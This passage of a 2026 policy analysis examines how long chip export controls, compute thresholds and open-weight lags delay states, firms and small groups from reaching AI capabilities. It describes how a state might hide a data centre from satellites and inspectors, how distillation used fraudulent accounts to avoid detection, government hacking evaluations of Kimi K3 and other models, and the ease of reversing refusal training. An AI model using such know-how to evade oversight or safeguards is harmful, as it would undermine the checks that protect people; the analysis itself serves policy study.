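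Forecasts from autumn 2026 fit the later date better than the earlier one. Heffernan reports that SMIC makes the processors for Huawei's current and next generations on its existing process, and that Epoch AI does not expect the three-to-four-year gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's to narrow before 2030. New Atlas' *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027 and plans new generations in 2028 and 2029. A faster design would help, but Huawei can't sell many of these chips unless SMIC and the memory makers raise their output.

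In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. He estimates Huawei's capacity at about 750,000 chips in 2026 for all of China's AI companies together, and expects the chip shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but Tom's Hardware points out that it fits the company's history of repeatedly failing to train a model on Huawei chips and going back to Nvidia's.

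### How the totals compare

ChinaTalk puts China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That is about an eighth of the roughly 20 million in the world, or about 9 per cent without the rented chips. The lower share is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10 per cent, reported in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, which gives the United States 75 per cent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China.

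A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese companies and agencies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within a factor of ten. A foreign government would most like to know about government surveillance, military-related and industrial uses, but the second article gives its figure for these, 45,000 H100-equivalents, with the least confidence, because military AI leaves almost no public trace.

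The newer IFP study gives a higher figure of 4.6 million for 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million for 2027. The 2027 figure includes 2.8 million rented abroad, which the US rule of November 2026 puts in doubt. If China lost all of these, it would still have about 6 million in 2027, more than it has now. But American companies' compute is also growing quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, so China could double its supply and still fall further behind.

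National totals can also make China look closer to the frontier than it is, because no single developer has all the chips. Huawei's data centre complex at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, that it has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI computing. It has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

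The controls did not cause all of this difference. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected five large American companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's main companies. Chinese companies would presumably spend more if they could buy better chips, but probably still less than the Americans. Nobody has measured how much of the gap would remain without controls.

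### Could a state hide a large data centre?

China does not need to hide a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and Huawei builds its largest ones openly. Hidden sites would matter more if they held smuggled chips, or if China had signed a treaty limiting AI development. Hidden sites could also make national compute totals wrong.

Hiding 100,000 H100s would mean hiding a very large site. Each chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so the chips alone need about 70 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the total at about 130 megawatts once the rest of each server is included. Almost all of that power turns into heat, and the large cooling equipment needed to remove it uses more power still. *How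 to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a building size of 2,000 square metres for 10,000 chips. If that scaled up, the building for 100,000 would cover around 20,000 square metres, or nearly three football pitches.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision most developers use for training. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The next table gives the time for smaller sites and the signs that Koopmanschap and Barten expect an observer to find.

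| H100s | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | 1 month | Very large cooling plant and power supply |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | 9 to 10 months | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 8 years | Little to distinguish it from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 80 years | None |

Satellites are the most useful tool against an uncooperative state because they can be used without anyone's permission. The main clue to a data centre is its cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, but only 3 per cent of smaller buildings do, so a row of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software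 found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Public satellite images also show the transmission lines that a very large site needs.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre because its demand stays high day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. But investigators need the utility's cooperation to see its records, and a state hiding a site would be unlikely to allow it.

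Supply-chain accounting subtracts the chips with known owners from the total that factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster but doesn't show where the chips are. Suppliers of other data centre equipment also keep records, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspectors could use.

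Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers using all these methods together could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, observers could not rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000, although one near the upper end would be hard to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, and the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

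Better algorithms will make this limit less useful over time. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after four years a site with 1,000 H100s could take just over a month to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today, and satellites would probably miss that site. Detection can therefore help confirm that a state has no secret frontier programme, but it can't delay the state for long in reaching a particular capability.

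### Has the window already closed?

There is a good case that compute controls can no longer keep China from reaching a fixed capability, or will stop doing so within months. Even ChinaTalk's lowest estimate gives China access to 18 times the 100,000 H100-equivalents that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month. A government that made one capability a national priority could gather enough chips for it, or try to steal the weights instead of training a model.

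The observed lag supports this view. The formula for a chip-limited state gives a wait of 2.5 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and 1.5 years if sixfold, assuming the state has a sixteenth of the leader's training compute and no growth in its own supply. IFP's own analysis gives about 13 months, which would correspond to roughly 13-fold progress a year, a rate within the faster estimates of catch-up progress. According to Heffernan, IFP thinks Chinese developers cut that time by about half by distilling American models, which leaves the observed lag of 6.5 months.

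An average lag can hide longer ones in particular fields. Heffernan reports that a joint US-UK assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, performed significantly below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. Governments worry about those capabilities more than about most others. A 6.5-month delay in general ability might therefore mean a longer delay in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and defenders would need to know which delay applies to them.

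The disadvantage in scale looks more durable. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies, based on Epoch AI's figures for national shares of compute. That would matter for tasks where more copies get more done, such as searching software for flaws or running research experiments. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest the shortage will last until at least 2030, while Liang reportedly estimates that it will last until about 2029. Alibaba's chief executive has warned that his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times.

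The shortage may hurt China less than the totals imply. The H20s that China bought in large numbers are good at inference, and the country has plenty of electricity to run less efficient chips. Time reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, which leaves chips as its main constraint. Chinese developers may also find ways to run their models with less compute. These factors would not close a sevenfold gap, but they could make it smaller in practice than it is in H100-equivalents.

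The months after the November 2026 rule will test the claim that the window for fixed capabilities has closed. Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips that made up nearly a quarter of the country's supply. If their best models fall well over a year behind and stay there, compute controls can delay a state's access to new capabilities by more than the record so far suggests. The claim would also be wrong if the most dangerous capabilities needed huge amounts of compute each time someone used them, because a state could then train or steal a suitable model and still be unable to do much with it.

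China's chip shortage would not last if SMIC's yields and China's supply of usable HBM both rose sharply, or if a Chinese EUV machine were printing chips in volume well before 2030. A simple indicator is Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, which is now about 4 per cent. A rise to 15 or 20 per cent within two years would mean that China was overcoming the main bottlenecks. Beijing could also ease the shortage by admitting the H200s in Hong Kong, but they would provide only a single boost unless more were shipped.

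Controls can hold back most states for much longer than China, because most have no advanced chip industry. After the United States and China, the largest shares of the world's AI compute belong to the European Union, Norway and Japan, which can buy American chips because Washington allows it. A state that Washington refuses to supply, and that has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei, can't expect to reach the frontier while the restrictions hold. It might still smuggle in a few thousand chips. With 5,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, training an equally capable model two years later would take about two months. Such a state is unlikely to wait even that long if it can rent chips abroad, pay for access to someone else's model or download the weights.

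## How long can controls hold back a firm?

A firm can often afford compute that a small group cannot, but unlike a state, it has to obey laws that others make. Officials can inspect its premises, fine it, make it apply for licences or stop its suppliers from selling to it. How long a control delays a firm therefore depends on both how many chips it can get and which governments have authority over it. If a firm's own government bans a kind of model and enforces the ban, the firm has to wait until the ban ends, however cheap compute becomes.

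Enforcement can be slow even against a company within reach of American investigators. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean law enforcement. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, until 23 November 2026. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China.

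Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are harder to regulate because American officials can't inspect their offices or fine them in China. Washington has to act through the companies they depend on, including chip sellers, data centre operators and the American developers whose models they use.

### What a training-compute threshold catches

A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards, but nobody can predict a model's abilities as reliably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using a compute threshold to pick out models for closer inspection, not to measure how dangerous they are.

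The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, but a firm can avoid it by staying out of that market. Testing may delay a model's release but not its training.

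Regulators also have to decide which operations to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU's total also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so a developer can't get under the threshold just by moving work to those stages.

Several well-known Chinese models from 2024 and 2025 appear to fall below the threshold. Their technical reports give the number of training tokens and the number of parameters, or weights, used for each token. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six, a standard rule of thumb, gives the approximate number of pre-training operations.

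| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Moonshot | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | Z.ai | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |

Newer models may be above it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion total parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

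The published training costs are low but incomplete. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The report says this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek later gave a cost of $294,000 for its reasoning model, R1, but this excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. When journalists reported a cost of $4.6 million for a later version of Kimi K2, Moonshot's founder replied that the number was not official and that research and experiments were a major part of the cost. The published figures are therefore closer to the cost of repeating a known training method than of developing one.

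At V3's price per operation, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million. The next table uses the same rates of progress as before, 1.4-fold a year for hardware and threefold or sixfold for algorithms.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^25 operations | Operations needed to match today's 10^25 model, at 3× a year | The same at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $17 million | 10^25 | 10^25 |
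| 2 | $8.7 million | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 4 | $4.4 million | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

A fixed threshold covers more firms over time because more of them can afford to cross it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that pace, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would cross it in less than two years.

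As algorithms improve, the same threshold misses increasingly capable models. After four years of threefold annual progress, matching today's 10^25 model would cost roughly $55,000. The Commission can lower the threshold, but that would bring in many small firms. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, but only if it knows what the model can do.

### Renting chips in another country

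Chips rented abroad could increase China's compute by at least 60 per cent in 2026, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Insider reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand.

If a firm that depended on rented chips to that extent lost all of them, it would have about five-eighths of its compute left. By the waiting-time formula for actors short of chips, it would reach each new capability about five months later if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about three months later if they improved sixfold. The delay would be longer for firms that rent most of their chips, and finding replacements would shorten it for any firm.

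The November 2026 rule puts pressure on data centre owners because American officials can't easily reach the Chinese tenants. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an operator that was already supplying large amounts of compute to companies from China or other listed countries has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. This threat is serious for operators that expect to buy more American chips. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company.

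An operator might rent chips to a Chinese customer after they were imported for a European one. Under the new rule, it needs a licence for that change of use, even if another company imported the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Customer checks are supposed to reveal such arrangements. BIS expects chip sellers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them, according to National Law Review. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale. The seller also has to consider whether an apparently acceptable customer is training models for a Chinese company. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud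 companies voluntarily report suspicious customers, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A firm can still do useful work within the rule's limit of about 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, but only about four months to complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work as a single system, so a firm can't avoid the limit by dividing one large run between connected sites. It might still be able to rent smaller, unconnected clusters for experiments or for serving users.

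The rule may also face a legal challenge. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology that a seller sends to someone, and a company that rents out computing time sends none of these. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clearer authority. The House of Representatives took up the bill on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) and passed it, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without the act.

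Congress could remove some of that doubt by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would also restrict remote access and is due to go into the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. But accounts of the act differ. Eastland says it would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it would permanently ban both sales and remote access, so firms don't yet know when, or whether, the ban would end.

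Rented chips are easier to take away than smuggled ones because the operator can close the customer's account. But a customer that has already finished training and downloaded the weights keeps the model.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

To distil another company's model, a firm sends it many questions or tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The firm needs only an account, not the model's weights. As Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission.

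In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations, and in April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That month OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models.

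Kratsios made a more specific accusation in July, citing US government information. He said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy thanked him and called such distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage".

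Beijing had earlier called such accusations groundless. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. The public evidence includes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's outputs could explain this, but K3 could also have picked up the name from Claude conversations posted online.

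Even if Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges is right, it doesn't show how much the copied answers helped. At 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. At 10,000 tokens each, they would come to about 1 per cent. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could help a great deal in post-training, where developers use much less data and good examples are expensive to produce.

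The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation roughly halves China's lag, from about 13 months to 6.5. This is possible but hard to check. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the stronger model's answers, which outsiders can't do with K3. Distillation becomes less useful as a follower catches up, because there is less left to learn from the stronger model's answers.

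### Why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking

K3 outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several general benchmarks, including some for programming, according to The Insider. It did much worse when British and American government institutes jointly tested its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai.

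| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for exploiting software flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Exploits that gave full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The first two rows come from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate stages. The third row comes from a test in which a model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

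The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluation was preliminary and covered only a few tests, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a firm training its model on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming and few of exploits. K3 could then match leading models on standard benchmarks without learning their most dangerous skills.

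The explanation fits the results, but so do others. Moonshot may have spent less on teaching K3 to hack, or lacked the compute for it. Evaluators could test K3 on other subjects that American developers block, such as dangerous biology, and on closely related subjects they allow. If K3 were weak only on the blocked subjects, that would be much better evidence that Moonshot had copied Claude.

If the explanation is right, the safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model also make its most dangerous skills harder for competitors to copy. A firm could still close the gap in hacking without using Claude, by letting its own model practise on software with known flaws and rewarding successful attacks. This would take compute, so chip controls might slow it down, but the evaluation measured the gap in test scores and does not estimate how many months closing it would take.

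## What ends the window for small groups?

For most small groups, the window ends when a developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability they want. These groups can't afford to train such a model themselves, and companies that sell access to closed models can refuse them access. Unless someone leaks or steals a model first, their wait depends mainly on the open-weight lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Recent measurements of this lag range from about two months to a little over seven, partly because researchers test different skills and count the time differently.

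### Why small groups rarely train their own models

At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, a small group with $10,000 could buy about 6 × 10^21 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thousand times as many. Its speculative estimate for xAI's closed model Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26, or about 85,000 times as many. Baichuan-7B, a small Chinese model from 2023 that is weak by current standards, took eight times what the group could buy.

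Decentralised training might let small groups avoid the cost of owning a large cluster. Participants in different places each contribute some chips, and software combines their work over the internet. Internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre, so participants have to compress their updates and exchange them less often.

In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used decentralised training to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, the largest such run reported by March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It is also slightly less than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone has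 been able to download since August 2025. If decentralised runs grew tenfold every year, they would take three years to reach the size of Grok 4's, and the largest centralised runs would have grown by then too.

A decentralised run also needs many contributors, who would all know about the project, so it is better suited to building a public model than a secret one. If the contributors publish the result, it becomes another open-weight model that anyone can download.

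### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, including finding and exploiting software flaws, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest suited an expert with more than ten years' experience.

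The researchers then looked for closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The matches were the same on a larger set of 96 tasks with more tokens allowed for each.

AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack on a corporate network, the same 32-step test it later gave to Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

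AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them. A poor result also has more than one possible cause. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which could mean it lacked the skill for the next step or could not keep working through a long plan.

AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. But AISI matched the two newer open-weight models with closed models released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had ever measured. Open developers took four months to match Anthropic's February model on narrow tasks, but they might take longer to match the April models.

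The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a statistical method from school testing, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model completes a task is then:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. The method puts models on a single scale even when they have not all taken the same tests. On the hacking scale, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a wider scale that also covered software engineering, science and mathematics, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

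### Why the estimates differ

In Epoch AI's results, by contrast, open-weight models lag closed ones by less in general ability than in hacking. To measure general ability, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier study of 2023 to October 2025.

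"Not significantly better" is a generous test, because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in as few as 5 per cent of repeated resamples of its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, the same as CAISI's overall result. Most of the apparent disagreement about general ability may therefore come from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

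The hacking estimates are harder to reconcile. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model of autumn 2026, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI tested the older GLM-5.2 with different tasks, before open developers had much chance to respond to the advances of April. The estimates may also count back from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as about equal to the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October rather than from the day Z.ai released the weights.

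The choice of starting date can change an estimate of how far open models lag by a month or more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the meantime. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

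The lag measured when an open model is released is the wait for the score that model has just reached. Anyone who needs a slightly higher score has to wait for the next open model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 fell short of that early in 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it in April with 151.6, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out. The scores are uncertain by several points, but the example shows that the wait for a particular score can be twice the average lag.

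Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones from the length of the tasks each can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The estimate was 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely while closed developers have so much more compute. Mozilla's technology chief has also described the report as partly advocacy for open models.

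| Measurement | What it tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, several fields | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 with stricter matching |
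| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

Many of these figures probably understate the lag, because open developers seem to tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on a public test of graduate-level science questions, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. But on a software engineering test that CAISI has never published, it scored 41.7 per cent against Opus 4.8's 60.7. Z.ai had said its model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

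An analysis on the LessWrong forum, *how far behind are open models*, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. But Epoch AI's index uses different benchmarks, so the correction may not apply.

Poor hosting can make open models look worse than they are. Researchers who want to keep their test questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run the models badly. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, where it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. AISI used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

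Closed developers also keep some models private for months or never release them. A window measured from when a capability first appears inside a company would therefore be longer than the published lag. Defenders could use the extra months only if the company told them about the capability.

For planning a defence, the short estimates matter more than the average, because a single early release would end the window. By Raschka's measure, the leading Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the leading American one. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, small groups would still get the same general ability roughly three months later.

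### What it takes to run a leading open model

Anyone can download the weights of a leading model, but few people own a computer that can run it, mainly because it needs so much memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and the published files come to about 1.56 terabytes. The best consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so the files alone would fill about 49 of them.

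According to Tom's Hardware, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips for Kimi K3. Mozilla's own configuration, meant for serving many users, lists 64 or more. A small group would probably rent the chips. If each cost $5 an hour, eight would cost $960 a day. A rental that small is far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

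Most groups would not need a dedicated server, because many companies host open models and charge by the token. AISI compared costs using developers' advertised prices. For the simulated network attack, it assumed a run of 100 million tokens. It calculated the cost per task only for narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Pair of models | Cost of one simulated attack | Cost per narrow task |
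|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

A group with $10,000 could pay for about 217 such attacks with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. Doubling the price of compute would halve those numbers, but the group could still try many times. The cost of running a model therefore does little to extend the window for a group that wants to carry out one attack.

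Hosting companies can monitor their customers and refuse requests, much as closed developers do. But a customer who is turned away by one host can try another, or rent chips and run the model privately, where no host sees the requests.

Training builds a model's refusals into its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a harmful purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse, so even a model that refused all of these requests would give little lasting protection.

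### When a capability reaches a home computer

A group that wants to work entirely on its own hardware has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 study that found models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. The best open models then lagged the frontier by about three months, so fitting a capability onto one card took up to nine months more.

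Newer scores fit that estimate. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, its hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. At four bits each, the weights take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card. Flash scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. The comparison is rough because the score has an error range of about ten points and compressing the weights to four bits might lower it.

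Mozilla's figures from September 2026 also show a large gap between the best open models and those that fit on one graphics processor. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that a single server could run was 10 points below the leading model of any kind, and the best that could fit on one graphics processor was 23 points below.

For *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), RAND researcher Prateek Puri used the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six benchmarks to track the model size needed to reach a given average score. The size needed for 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. If that rate applied to the most capable models, one as good as Kimi K3 would need about 156 gigabytes in a year and about 16 gigabytes in two, small enough for a consumer card. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate but close to Toner's "couple of years". However, Puri's sample is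 old. Its best model scored 52 per cent, and its newest Llama models were from version 3.3.

Puri also estimated how much computing power several kinds of attack would take using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based these attacks on real cases of disinformation, fraudulent email, voice cloning and faked images. He divided each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or generating a few seconds of speech, and measured the computing power each needed on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He then varied details such as model size and message length to get a range for each campaign.

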